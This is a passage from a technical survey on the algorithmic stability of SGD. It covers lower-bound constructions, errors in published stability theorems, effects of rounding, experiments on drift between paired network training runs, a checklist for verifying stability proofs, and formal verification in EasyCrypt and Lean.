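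With momentum or SVRG, two runs whose parameters and memories agree receive the same update at any step that doesn't use the changed example, and a difference in memory enters the update linearly. In adaptive methods, the memory scales the gradient, so a stability proof must also bound how much one example can change the scaling. Adding a positive constant to $\sqrt{s_t}$ limits this effect, but the resulting bound grows as the constant shrinks.

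## How tight the bounds are, in theory and in measured training runs

An upper bound on drift may far exceed the drift in any actual training run. We can test a bound in theory by constructing a loss and two neighbouring datasets for which the runs separate as much as possible. If that drift matches the bound up to a constant, no proof under the same assumptions can improve the bound by more than a constant factor. Measurements on real networks show how large the drift is for losses and data used in practice.

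### A bad case for nonsmooth losses

Bassily and colleagues construct a convex loss for which the $\eta\sqrt T$ term appears in full. Every ordinary example has the loss

$$\max\{0,\;w_1-\nu,\;\dots,\;w_D-\nu\},$$

and the changed example in $S$ has a very weak linear loss, $-(w_1+\dots+w_D)/K$ with $K$ large. $S'$ contains only ordinary examples. Both runs start at zero and use full-batch descent.

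The run on $S'$ never moves, because the ordinary loss is flat at zero. On $S$, the linear loss raises every coordinate by $\eta/(nK)$ in the first step. This increase is larger than the threshold $\nu$, so the unit vector $e_1$ is now a subgradient of the ordinary loss. The second step lowers the first coordinate by almost $\eta$, which takes it out of the maximum. The third step lowers the second coordinate, and so on. After $t$ of these steps, the run is at about $-\eta(e_1+\dots+e_t)$. The next subgradient, $e_{t+1}$, is orthogonal to this position, so by Pythagoras the squared drift grows by $\eta^2$ per step.

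With $\eta=0.01$, $T=2{,}500$ and $n=10{,}000$, the drift reaches 0.5. The upper bound $2G\eta(\sqrt T+T/n)$ is 1.005, while for smooth losses the bound would be 0.005. The first bound is about twice the drift because it covers the case where the two runs' subgradients point in opposite directions, but here one run does not move.

The same loss works for SGD. After SGD first samples the changed example, every step on an unchanged example lowers a new coordinate. Averaging the iterates barely helps, since the average still lies about $\eta\sqrt{T/3}$ from zero.

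The construction needs at least $\min(T,1/\eta^2)$ parameters, one for each step until the run reaches the edge of the unit ball. It also needs a particular subgradient when several coordinates tie for the maximum. The average of the tied unit vectors is also a valid subgradient, but it would keep the drift near $\eta/\sqrt D=0.0002$. Bassily and colleagues let an adversary choose the subgradient, but giving each coordinate a slightly different threshold makes this unnecessary by preventing ties.

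The fixed starting point is harder to avoid because the coordinates all tie only in a tiny region around zero, which a random start would usually miss. Rotating the loss at random gives only an uninformative lower bound. Bassily and colleagues leave open whether some bad case remains under random initialization.

### Smooth losses

For smooth convex losses, the linear loss already showed that the bound on drift is exact. *Stability of SGD* adds curved examples. It gives a lower bound of $\frac{G}{2n}\sum_t\eta_t$ for convex losses, but the $G$ should be $G^2$, because the printed bound would exceed the upper bound $\frac{2G^2}n\sum_t\eta_t$ whenever $G<1/4$. For strongly convex losses, it proves a lower bound of $1/(16\lambda n)$, of the same order as the upper bound $2G^2/(\lambda n)$.

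The paper also claims to improve the nonconvex bound of Hardt and colleagues. Its Theorem 5 states that, with step sizes $a/(\beta t)$, shuffled data and $T>n$, uniform stability is at most $2G^2T^a/n^{1+a}$. This bound can't be right, because a loss with a local maximum violates it.

We reuse the nonconvex section's settings of $\beta=10$, step sizes $0.1/t$, $G=1$, $T=50{,}000$ and $n=10{,}000$. Ordinary examples have the loss $1-5w^2$ near $w=0$, continued with slope $-1$ beyond $w=0.1$ until the loss reaches zero. Both runs start at $w=0$, the top of this loss. The run on $S$ never moves, because all its examples are ordinary and have zero gradient there. In $S'$, the changed example has slope $-1$ at the start.

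If the changed example first comes up at step $k$, it moves the run on $S'$ to $0.1/k$. Each ordinary step $s$ then multiplies the distance between the two runs by $1+1/s$, so the run on $S'$ reaches the steep part of the slope at about step $k^2$. The two runs end about 0.7 apart for $k=10$ and about 0.26 apart for $k=100$. The final distance averages about 0.009 over the random position of the changed example. The loss on a test example with slope 1 changes by the same amount.

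Theorem 5 would limit the change to 0.001. The proof averages over the time of the first hit, but its lemma assumes only that no hit has happened before that time, so the hit still has probability $1/n$ in the lemma. For small $a$, the contradiction appears only at larger $n$, because the two orders differ by a factor of $n^a$. The paper's version for sampling with replacement has an extra logarithm and also fails for large $n$.

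In this example, the first-hit bound of Hardt and colleagues is 0.02, less than three times the true value. Its dependence on $T$ and $n$ also cannot be improved, because hits in roughly the first $T^{q/(q+1)}$ steps, where $q=\beta c$, separate the two runs by a constant distance.

Full-batch descent does much worse on the same hilltop. It uses the changed example from the first step, and the runs always end about 0.26 apart. Hardt and colleagues had noted that full-batch descent lacks SGD's protected early period.

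With constant steps of 0.01, even SGD has no useful uniform stability here. A step on the changed example moves the run by 0.01. The distance then grows by 10 percent per step until it reaches 0.1, after which the run moves down the slope. About 115 steps after the run first uses the changed example, the loss has changed by almost 1. Nearly every run has used that example after one pass, so the theory's vacuous bound is nearly tight in the worst case.

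*Stability of SGD* gives a lower bound of $e^{aT/2}/n^2$ for constant step sizes. A limit on the gradients eventually stops the exponential growth, as it does for the upper bound.

### Fast convergence limits stability

Chen and colleagues obtain a different kind of lower bound, one that applies to every algorithm. The expected excess risk is at most uniform stability plus optimization error. But statistics limits how small the excess risk can be: for any method that learns from $n$ examples, some smooth convex problem has an expected excess risk of at least $m/\sqrt n$, where $m$ depends on the smoothness and the size of the region. Hence, in the worst case over such problems,

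$$\text{stability}+\text{optimization error}\ge\frac m{\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose that stability is at most $s(T)/n$ and that the optimization error does not depend on $n$. Then the optimization error is at least $m/\sqrt n-s(T)/n$ for every $n$. The best choice is $\sqrt n=2s(T)/m$, which gives

$$\text{optimization error}\ge\frac{m^2}{4\,s(T)}.$$

Gradient descent has $s(T)=2\eta G^2T$, so on smooth convex losses it cannot converge faster than order $1/T$, which matches its known rate. Any method that converges at a rate of order $1/T^2$ must have $s(T)$ of at least order $T^2$. For SGD with steps $t^{-\alpha}$, stability is of order $T^{1-\alpha}/n$, so its optimization error is at least of order $T^{-(1-\alpha)}$. Chen and colleagues used this lower bound to prove a conjecture by Moulines and Bach about the best rate for $\alpha$ between $2/3$ and 1.

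The argument limits how stable a fast method can be, but it doesn't guarantee that a slow method is stable. Attia and Koren's construction for Nesterov's method shows that stability can be far worse than the trade-off requires. The trade-off also concerns the hardest problems, so on an easy problem, such as one where some model fits the data perfectly, a method can converge quickly and still have a small generalization gap.

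For strongly convex losses the sum is at least of order $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

### Large drift without overfitting

In Bassily and colleagues' example, the runs are far apart, yet the model generalizes almost perfectly. The ordinary loss is zero at both endpoints, and the linear loss is so weak that its value hardly changes. The uniform stability parameter is still large if we allow a third kind of example with loss $-(w_1+\dots+w_D)/\sqrt D$, because this loss differs by 0.5 between the runs. But if that example never occurs in the data, it contributes nothing to the generalization gap. *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (2021) points out that the same technique proves that SGD is unstable even in settings where it generalizes.

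To show that a method overfits, a construction has to give the model a low training loss and a high loss on new data. A standard ingredient is a function due to Feldman, in which each training example penalizes a random half of a huge set of nearly orthogonal directions. With $n$ examples, the probability that none of them penalizes a given direction is $2^{-n}$. If the dimension of the space is a large enough multiple of $n$, there are enough nearly orthogonal directions that some of them probably go unpenalized. Moving along such a direction adds no penalty on the training data, but a new example penalizes it with probability one half. A second term in the loss steers the algorithm towards one of these directions.

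Vansover-Hager and colleagues made this work for SGD that reuses its data. With the usual step size of order $1/\sqrt n$, one pass gives an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$, but one more pass can raise it to a constant. From the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess risk is of order

$$\frac1{\eta T}+\eta\sqrt T,$$

with matching upper and lower bounds. Under sampling with replacement, the same rate holds after order $n\log n$ steps, which is about how long it takes to use every example at least once. The construction has about 512 parameters per training example.

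With a smaller step size, the expression returns to order $1/\sqrt n$ only after order $n$ passes. The best $\eta$ for a given $T$ makes it about $2T^{-1/4}$. For $n=10{,}000$, ignoring constants, that is 0.17 after two passes, compared with 0.01 after one pass at the usual step size.

During the first pass, the stability bound is misleading for a different reason, because the training loss and the loss on new data can differ by a large amount with the training loss being the higher one. Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove that the training loss after one pass can exceed its minimum by order $\eta\sqrt n$, which is a constant at the usual step size, even though the loss on new data is nearly optimal. Schliserman (2024), in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, had given a similar example with about $n^2$ parameters.

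Full-batch descent uses every example from the first step, so it has no safe first pass. Livni (2024) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that, with the usual settings, the method's gap can be of order $d/n+1/\sqrt n$ in dimension $d$, up to logarithms. If $d>n$, full-batch descent needs at least order $1/\epsilon^4$ steps to reach excess risk $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=1/\sqrt n$ that is $n^2$ steps, the number in Bassily and colleagues' guarantee. *Never Go Full Batch* extends such lower bounds to every method that uses only full-batch gradients.

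The role of the $\eta T/n$ term is less settled. Burla and Livni (2026) prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{\eta T/n^{1.5}}$ on the gap of full-batch descent in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, while the best upper bound they cite is of order $\eta T/n$. For $n=10{,}000$, the upper bound becomes vacuous at about $\eta T=10{,}000$, but the lower bound reaches a constant only at about $\eta T=1{,}000{,}000$.

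These results cover general nonsmooth convex losses, and the stability bounds are looser for many familiar losses. Linear models with bounded weights and a Lipschitz loss, such as the hinge loss, have a small generalization gap for all weights at once. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open whether multi-pass SGD can still have a high excess risk for these models. The exact excess risk of multi-pass SGD on smooth losses is also an open question.

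### Rounded parameters

In the cases above the bounds hold, even where they are too loose to be informative about the gap. Rounding can make a bound false, because it breaks the assumption that each update is an exact gradient step. Shin and Park also study how the gap itself behaves, and the example from the smooth section shows the difference.

That example has a linear loss and a parameter on a grid. Let $G=1$ and let zeros and ones be equally likely. Rounded full-batch descent then moves only if more than half of the 10,000 examples are ones. The values after 50,000 steps are as follows.

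| | Exact arithmetic | Rounded updates |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | 0.05 | 500 |
| Expected generalization gap | 0.0125 | 1.0 |

The standard bound $2G^2\eta T/n$ is 0.1, so the rounded algorithm violates it by a factor of ten. The rounded algorithm's uniform stability still bounds the gap, but it is 500 times too large. Changing one example matters only if the number of ones is right at the threshold, which for random data has probability of order $1/\sqrt n$. Shin and Park prove that the gap for two-valued data is at most $2G^2\eta T/\sqrt n$, and no argument through uniform stability can give this rate.

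Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the average is correct, removes the sharp threshold but introduces a dependence on the number of parameters. For example, suppose two runs with a million parameters differ by 0.00001 in every coordinate, so they are 0.01 apart, and the grid spacing is 0.001. If one run lies on the grid, about 10,000 coordinates of the other round up to the next grid point, and the distance grows to about 0.1.

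Shin and Park's model does not match all low-precision training. Many systems keep a high-precision copy of the parameters and round only during the forward pass. Floating-point numbers are also unevenly spaced, and computed gradients contain their own rounding errors.

### Pairs of networks trained on neighbouring datasets

Hardt and colleagues measured how far a network's parameters drift when one training example changes. They removed a random example from the training set and called the rest $S$. To get $S'$, they replaced a random element of $S$ with the removed example. They then trained the same network on both datasets with the same random seed. They recorded the distance between the parameters of each layer every 100 updates, and training and test error once per pass over the data.

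| Data | Network | Details |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Small convolutional network | Batches of 60 |
| CIFAR-10 images | Three convolutional layers | Constant steps, no regularization or data augmentation |
| ImageNet images | AlexNet | Regularization, dropout and data augmentation |
| Penn Treebank text | Two-layer recurrent network | 929,000 training words, batches of 20 |

The distance grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory gives an exponential bound. The loss is not convex for these networks, so only the nonconvex bounds apply, and with constant step sizes those soon become vacuous. The experiment does not contradict them, because it uses random pairs of datasets and so measures average drift more than the worst case. A hilltop start like the one above may be very rare.

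Halving the step size roughly halved the generalization gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10. The convex bound $2G^2\eta T/n$ is also proportional to the step size $\eta$. The generalization gap and the distance between the parameters tended to rise together. On ImageNet, model size mattered much less than step size.

The distance also grew much faster when Hardt and colleagues made the substitution at the start of each pass through ImageNet than when they made it at the end. This supports the idea behind the first-hit argument, that early hits increase the distance most.

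On simulated logistic regression, which satisfies the assumptions of the convex theory, Chen and colleagues found that stability bounds tracked the gap better than simple bounds that hold for all parameters at once. *Stability of SGD* notes that growth with $T$, as in the convex bound, is still uncommon in practice. For linear models whose inputs vary enough in every direction they span, it proves an average-case bound of order $1/n$ that does not grow with $T$, even with regularization $\mu$ as weak as order $1/n^4$. But the theorem limits the step size to about $\mu/2$ when the other constants are 1, so a step of 0.01 needs $\mu$ to be at least about 0.02. At that $\mu$, the bound for normally distributed inputs with independent coordinates is about $80/n$, only slightly better than the $100/n$ that strong convexity alone gives.

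### How small changes grow during training

More recent experiments change the parameters directly. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) train a network up to some step, copy it, and add a small perturbation to one copy. They then train both copies on the same data with the same random choices, which isolates the effect of the ordinary steps that follow a single perturbation. One of their perturbations is an extra gradient step on a random batch, rescaled to a chosen length. This is close to the effect of a step that uses the changed example.

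Near the start of training, changing a single weight sent the two copies to clearly different solutions. Later in training, the effect was much smaller. Wider or shallower networks and a longer warm-up of the step size made training more stable, but did not remove the early sensitivity. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although more pretraining made some language models less stable. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same pattern with a perturbation of size $10^{-7}$.

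Both papers measure the loss barrier between the trained copies, which is the largest amount by which the training loss on the straight line between them rises above a linear interpolation:

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\big[F_S(\alpha w+(1-\alpha)w')-\alpha F_S(w)-(1-\alpha)F_S(w')\big].$$

The barrier is zero for a convex loss, so a positive barrier shows that the loss is not convex between the two runs. The proof that ordinary steps are nonexpansive assumes convexity, so neither it nor the convex bound applies to these runs.

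However, the growth was not exponential throughout training. Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between the copies did not follow the curve $e^{ct}$ predicted by a linear model of the dynamics. A product of factors $1+\eta\beta$, one for each step, is therefore far too pessimistic for these networks, because it assumes the steepest negative curvature along the line between the runs at every step.

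The copies also reached similar training and test performance, so even an exact bound on drift could give a very loose bound on the gap. The distance and the barrier were strongly correlated in some settings, but not in general.

The early sensitivity makes Hardt and colleagues' experiment harder to repeat. Even with a fixed random seed, graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from run to run, and the resulting rounding differences may grow just as the changed example's effect does. An experimenter therefore needs to use deterministic arithmetic, as Kwok and colleagues did, or measure how far apart two runs on identical data end up.

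### Steps beyond the smoothness limit

The bound for smooth convex losses can fail when $\eta>2/\beta$. On the parabola $\beta w^2/2$, with a step size 5 percent above this limit, the change in $w$ caused by one step on the changed example grows by a factor of almost 14,000 over the next 100 steps.

Neural networks often violate this condition. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained networks by full-batch gradient descent and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix of the training loss. This eigenvalue typically rose to about $2/\eta$ and then stayed at or slightly above that value. The training loss fluctuated from step to step but still fell over longer periods.

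Since $\beta$ must be at least the largest curvature along the path, the condition fails once the eigenvalue exceeds $2/\eta$. A smaller $\eta$ does not reliably restore the condition, because the curvature tends to rise to the new limit. The nonconvex bound still holds, since it places no upper limit on the step size, but it is vacuous for such runs.

For some convex losses, the violation is only temporary. For logistic loss with inputs of length 1, the step-size limit is 8. Suppose we use $\eta=20$. At margin zero, where the curvature along the input is $1/4$, a step multiplies small distances in that direction by 4. At margin 5 the curvature is only about 0.0066, and the same step multiplies them by 0.87. A proof that uses the curvature between the two runs at each step, rather than its largest possible value, can cover the later part of such a run.

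## Checking a finished stability proof

Most errors in published stability proofs are wrong constants that don't change the rate, but a few make the theorem false. Two checks come first because they need only the theorem's statement. The later checks cover the assumptions behind each step of the proof.

### Rescaling and the linear loss

If we multiply the loss by 10 and divide the step size by 10, every update stays the same, so the drift does too, but the change in loss, $G$ and $\beta$ all grow tenfold. A correct bound on the drift must therefore stay the same, and one on the change in loss must grow tenfold. The bound $2G^2\eta T/n$ on the change in loss does grow tenfold. The lower bound $\frac G{2n}\sum_t\eta_t$ in *Stability of SGD* should too, but it stays the same because it is missing a factor of $G$.

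The linear loss $zw$, with one example changed from $z=G$ to $z=-G$, gives exact values to compare with a claimed bound, because the drift is always $2G\eta$ times the number of hits. For SGD with replacement, with $G=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and $n=T=100$, the exact values are as follows.

| Quantity | Exact value |
|---|---|
| Expected final drift | 0.02 |
| Root-mean-square final drift | 0.0282 |
| Expected drift of the average of $w_1,\dots,w_T$ | 0.0101 |
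| Expected change in loss on a test example with slope 1 | 0.02 |
| Expected generalization gap if $z$ is $\pm1$ with equal probability | 0.01 |
| Chance that the final drift exceeds 0.1 | 0.00053 |

An upper bound below one of these values is false. Repeating the test with larger $n$ and $T$ can expose a wrong rate that a large constant hides at $n=100$.

The linear loss cannot reveal an error about the step size or about growth at ordinary steps, because those steps leave its drift unchanged. The parabola $\beta w^2/2$ tests the step size, and the hilltop $-\beta w^2/2$ tests the growth.

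### Is the next index independent of the current drift?

A proof that multiplies the expected drift by a hit probability of $1/n$ needs the next index to be independent of all earlier steps. Sampling with replacement guarantees this, but shuffling does not. With $n=2$ and one shuffled pass, if the first step is not a hit, the second must be. The drift on the linear loss is then $2G\eta$, while a hit probability of $1/2$ would give an expected drift of $G\eta$.

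After $t_0$ steps of the first pass without a hit, the chance of a hit at the next step is $1/(n-t_0)$. For $n=10{,}000$, this is $1/9{,}900$ after 100 steps and $1/5{,}000$ after half a pass. The error appears in a proof as an expectation conditional on "no hit so far", followed by a factor of $1/n$. It is easy to miss in the nonconvex theorem of Hardt and colleagues because the first-hit argument usually conditions on a short initial period, where $1/(n-t_0)$ is close to $1/n$.

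Samplers that favour examples with a high current loss cause a worse problem. The paired runs have different parameters, so they may select different examples even when neither selects the changed one. Suppose the rule always picks the example with the largest loss, and two unchanged examples have losses of 0.501 and 0.500 in one run but 0.500 and 0.501 in the other. The runs then use different examples and can move $2G\eta$ further apart in that step, although neither used the changed example.

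### Is it the mean drift or the root-mean-square drift?

After one step on the linear loss, the drift is $2G\eta$ with probability $1/n$ and zero otherwise. Its mean is $2G\eta/n$ and its root-mean-square is $2G\eta/\sqrt n$. For $G=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and $n=10{,}000$, the mean is 0.000002 and the root-mean-square is 0.0002.

The mean never exceeds the root-mean-square, so a bound on the root-mean-square also bounds the mean. The reverse inference is an error, for example when a proof squares a bound on $\mathbb E\,\delta_t$ and uses it as a bound on $\mathbb E\,\delta_t^2$. After one step, this makes the mean square too small by a factor of $n$. After many passes the mean and root-mean-square nearly agree, so a numerical test exposes the error more clearly at $T=1$ than at $T=50{,}000$.

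### Is the step size small enough for every lemma?

A theorem that combines several lemmas needs the smallest of their step-size limits. Some common limits are as follows, with $\beta=1$ and, where it applies, $\lambda=0.01$.

| Fact that the proof uses | Condition on the step size | Largest allowed step |
|---|---|---|
| Convex steps are nonexpansive | $\eta\le2/\beta$ | 2 |
| Strongly convex steps contract by $1-\eta\lambda$ | $\eta\le2/(\beta+\lambda)$ | 1.98 |
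| Training losses add up to at most $D^2/\eta$ (if $F(w^*)=0$) | $\eta\le1/(2\beta)$ | 0.5 |
| Strong convexity and smoothness, used separately | $\eta<2\lambda/\beta^2$ | below 0.02 |
| Heavy-ball momentum with $\mu=0.9$ | $\eta\le\frac{(1-\mu)^2}{\beta(1+\mu)(3-\mu)}$ | 0.0025 |

The fourth row comes from expanding the square, then bounding the inner product below by $\lambda\delta_t^2$ and the squared gradient difference above by $\beta^2\delta_t^2$. Each step then multiplies the squared distance by at most $1-2\eta\lambda+\eta^2\beta^2$. At $\eta=0.5$ this bound is 1.24, so the argument fails to show that the steps contract, although they do.

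Li and Daescu prove the strongly convex bound in this way, assuming $\eta\le\lambda/\beta^2$. Under that assumption, the two inequalities guarantee only a contraction factor of about $1-\eta\lambda/2$, and so a stability bound of $4G^2/(\lambda n)$. Their stated bound of $2G^2/(\lambda n)$ is correct, but proving it requires the sharper factor $1-\eta\lambda$.

The lemma must also describe the update the computer performs. For SGD with rounded parameters in one dimension, Shin and Park prove a bound of $(2G\eta+h)GT/n$, where $h$ is the grid spacing. With $G=1$, $\eta=h=0.01$ and five passes, the bound is 0.15, compared with 0.1 for exact arithmetic.

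### Is $G$ finite where the proof assumes strong convexity?

A $\lambda$-strongly convex loss has a finite $G$ only on a bounded region, and $G$ is at least $\lambda d/2$ if the region has diameter $d$. A theorem that assumes strong convexity and contains $G$ should therefore specify a bounded region or include a reason the iterates stay in one. Li and Daescu's statement includes neither.

A proof on a bounded region can still use the wrong value of $G$. Hardt and colleagues remark that $G$ is at most $\beta$ times the diameter of the region. This is true if each example's gradient vanishes somewhere in the region, but not in general. For the loss $\frac12(w-z)^2$ on $[0,1]$, $\beta=\lambda=1$ and the diameter is 1, so the remark would give $G\le 1$, but the gradient norm reaches 100 when $z=100$.

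The mistake can make the final bound false. Let $n=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.5$, with $z=0.5$ for the ordinary examples and the changed example moving from $100$ to $-100$. If the last step samples the changed example, projection leaves one run at 1 and the other at 0, and their losses on a test example with $z=100$ differ by 99.5. This alone contributes about 0.01 to the expected difference, but with $G=1$ the bound $2G^2/(\lambda n)$ would be 0.0002.

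### Does the proof compare both gradients at the same point?

In the lemma for nonsmooth losses, $a_t$ bounds the difference between the two runs' gradients at the same parameters, $w_t$. For full-batch descent, it is $2G/n$. A proof that uses this value to compare gradients at $w_t$ and $w'_t$ omits the difference due to the unchanged examples, whose gradients can also differ between the two points. For example, the hinge loss $\max(0,1-w)$ has subgradients $-1$ at 0.99 and 0 at 1.01. If nearly all examples have this loss, the average gradients differ by about 1, while $2G/n$ is only 0.0002 for $G=1$ and $n=10{,}000$.

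This error removes the $\sqrt T$ term from a nonsmooth bound. Checking the bound against the bad case that Bassily and colleagues constructed reveals the error, because the drift there can be a hundred times the false bound.

Proofs that replace $G$ with the training loss need a different comparison at a hit, one in which each gradient comes from the run that trains on that example. The intermediate-point argument contains $\nabla f(w'_t;z)$, but $z$ is not in $S'$, so the loss on new data controls this gradient. If the training loss is 0.01 and the loss on new data is 0.1, the self-bounding property limits the squared gradient to $0.2\beta$, rather than the $0.02\beta$ that the training loss would give.

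### Is the result about the last iterate or the average?

A bound that holds for the drift at every step also holds for the drift of any weighted average of the iterates, by the triangle inequality, but the converse is false. If the drift is zero for 99 steps and 1 at the hundredth, the uniform averages are 0.01 apart but the last iterates are 1 apart.

The mistake usually occurs when a proof adds a stability bound for one output to an optimization bound for another. In the linear-loss table, using the average's 0.0101 for the last iterate understates the last iterate's drift by almost half. Both bounds must also use the same definition of the average. For SGD with a fixed order, Bassily and colleagues return a weighted average of only the iterates at which the passes begin, so the optimization bound has to be for that average.

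### Does the stability notion support the guarantee?

*Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) stresses that a bound on the expected gap does not guarantee a small gap for the dataset at hand. On-average stability alone cannot guarantee one either. Suppose an algorithm memorizes its data if the first training example falls in a region of probability 0.01, and otherwise ignores the data. Its loss is 0 on training examples it has memorized and 1 in every other case. Averaged over datasets and positions, replacing a training example changes the loss on that example by about 0.01, and the expected gap is also 0.01. But the gap is 1 for one dataset in a hundred, so this average cannot guarantee a small gap with probability 99.9%. The problem does show up in the algorithm's uniform stability, which is 1.

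### A worked case: the chance of many hits

The Gaussian tail bound behind Theorem 3.3 of Bassily and colleagues shows why probability bounds deserve a numerical check. Let $N$ be the number of hits in $T$ steps of SGD with replacement. Its mean is $T/n$ and its variance is slightly less. To bound the drift with high probability, they need $N$ to stay below $T/n+\sqrt T$. The first version of their preprint, from June 2020, uses a tail bound whose exponent is the squared deviation divided by twice the variance:

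$$\exp\Big(-\frac{T}{2T/n}\Big)=e^{-n/2}.$$

With $n=T=10{,}000$ the variance is about 1 and the deviation is 100, far too large for this formula.

One line of arithmetic is enough to refute it. The chance that the first 101 steps are all hits is $(1/10{,}000)^{101}=10^{-404}$. The formula gives $e^{-5000}\approx10^{-2171}$ for the larger event of at least 101 hits at any time. The true probability of this event is close to that of exactly 101 hits,

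$$\binom{10{,}000}{101}\Big(\frac1{10{,}000}\Big)^{101}\Big(1-\frac1{10{,}000}\Big)^{9{,}899}\approx e^{-370}.$$

Bernstein's inequality gives a valid bound. For a sum of independent variables that never exceed their means by more than 1, with total variance $v$, the chance of a deviation of at least $s$ is at most $\exp\big(-\frac{s^2}{2(v+s/3)}\big)$. Put $s=\sqrt T$ and use $v\le T/n$:

$$\Pr\Big[N\ge\frac Tn+\sqrt T\Big]\le\exp\Big(-\frac1{2/n+2/(3\sqrt T)}\Big)\le\exp\Big(-\frac14\min\{n,3\sqrt T\}\Big).$$

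The exponent is of order $\min(n,\sqrt T)$, so it is proportional to $n$ only once $T$ reaches order $n^2$.

| $n$ | $T$ | Preprint's formula | True probability, about | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | $e^{-50}$ | $e^{-19}$ | $e^{-11.5}$ |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | $e^{-5000}$ | $e^{-370}$ | $e^{-146}$ |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000 | $e^{-5000}$ | $e^{-3870}$ | $e^{-3750}$ |

Bassily and colleagues recommend $T=n^2$, as in the last row, and there the correction changes little.

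The theorem as stated in that version is false, not just its proof. In one counterexample, the ordinary examples have zero loss, and the changed example has loss $Gw$ in $S$ and $-Gw$ in $S'$. For $n=T=10{,}000$, the theorem limits the drift to $4G\eta(\sqrt T+T/n)=404\,G\eta$. If the first 210 steps all sample the changed example and the training region is large enough, the runs end at least $420\,G\eta$ apart and their averages at least about $416\,G\eta$ apart. This happens with probability $10^{-840}$, far more than the failure probability of $10^{-2171}$ that the theorem allows.

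The repair weakens only the failure probability. The preprint's own lemma gives a term of $6G\eta\sqrt T$ in the drift bound, but the proof has 3 in place of the 6, and the theorem has 4. The comparison argument gives a drift of at most $2G\eta\sqrt T+2G\eta N$, so the theorem's drift bound holds whenever $N\le T/n+\sqrt T$. The bound on the expected drift is unaffected, because it uses only the mean of $N$.

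Such errors can matter at realistic probabilities. With $n=T=100$, the chance of at least six hits is 0.00053, while the variance-only formula gives 0.0000033 and Bernstein's inequality gives 0.009. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (2026) comes with short programs that compute exact binomial probabilities and test the replacement inequalities on every small case, and a similar program would have caught this mistake.

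### Deriving the bound in a program logic

A program logic is a set of rules for deriving facts about a program from facts about its parts. Barthe, Espitau and colleagues (2017) built one for pairs of runs in *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs*. Each statement bounds the expected distance between the two runs after a piece of code by $ax+b$, where $x$ is the distance before it, for some pairing of their random choices.

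For SGD on smooth convex losses, the derivation follows the usual proof. A rule for random cases combines the bounds for a hit and for an ordinary step:

$$\frac1n(x+2G\eta_t)+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)x=x+\frac{2G\eta_t}n.$$

A rule for loops composes these functions over $T$ steps, and the gradient bound converts distance into loss. The result is the familiar $\frac{2G^2}n\sum_t\eta_t$.

The rule for random cases requires a hit probability that holds from every pair of current states, so any proof that applies the rule correctly must pass the independence check. If the program shuffled its data in advance, the state would include the order, so the next step would be a hit with probability 0 or 1.

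Barthe and colleagues checked the convex proof in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for probabilistic programs. The EasyCrypt proof is about 400 lines long, and a third of those lines prove mathematical facts. In this version, they took the main properties of gradients and norms as axioms, so a reader still has to verify them. The logic covers only discrete random choices, which excludes Gaussian noise.

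For nonconvex losses, they derived the first-hit bound by hand, splitting the loop at $t_0$, but their software could not yet split loops. The proof works because the factor by which each step can stretch distances approaches 1 quickly enough. Steps can still stretch distances after $t_0$, so their informal explanation that SGD is already contracting by then is wrong. For example, with $\beta=10$ and $\eta_t=0.1/t$, the factor is 1.01 at $t=100$.

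Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity*, found a shorter derivation, which is also convenient by hand. It uses a single quantity, the current drift plus the increments still to come:

$$I_t=\delta_t+\frac{2G}n\sum_{s=t}^{T-1}\eta_s.$$

The proof only has to show that the expected value of $I_t$ never increases, because that value starts at the claimed bound and ends at the expected drift. With $G=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and $n=10{,}000$, each step removes 0.000002 from the sum and adds at most $0.02/10{,}000=0.000002$ to the expected drift.

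### Lean and other formal tools

Lean is a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Recent Lean projects cover much of the surrounding theory.

- *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) bounds the gap through a class of models' ability to fit random signs, without using stability.
- *AI4SLT* (2026) formalizes empirical processes, which describe how averages over a sample deviate from their means for many functions at once.
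- *OptProver* (2026) builds on Optlib, a library with subgradients and convergence proofs for gradient descent.
- *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) includes a machine-checked convergence theory for an accelerated gradient method, in 7,384 lines and with no added axioms.
- *ProofLoom* (2026) uses language-model agents to formalize convergence proofs in stochastic optimization.

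None of these proves SGD's stability bound, but adding the convex case should take only modest work. *ProofLoom* has to supply measurability and integrability conditions that published proofs skip. For uniform stability under sampling with replacement, most of these conditions are trivial, because the datasets are fixed and every expectation is a finite average over the $n^T$ possible index sequences. They are no longer trivial for the generalization gap, which averages over random datasets.

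Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) notes that only human experts can judge whether the statement has the intended meaning. A definition of stability can easily go wrong here because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, sets the supremum of an unbounded set of real numbers to 0 by convention. If someone defines uniform stability as the supremum of the changes in loss without requiring those changes to be bounded, an algorithm with unbounded changes would count as perfectly stable.

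A theorem's hypotheses also need checking. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) lists a generalization bound among its Lean-checked results, but the formal theorem assumes the key margin bound as a hypothesis. The paper discloses this in its index of theorems. The formalization has no missing proofs or added axioms, so a reader who checked only for those would miss the assumption.

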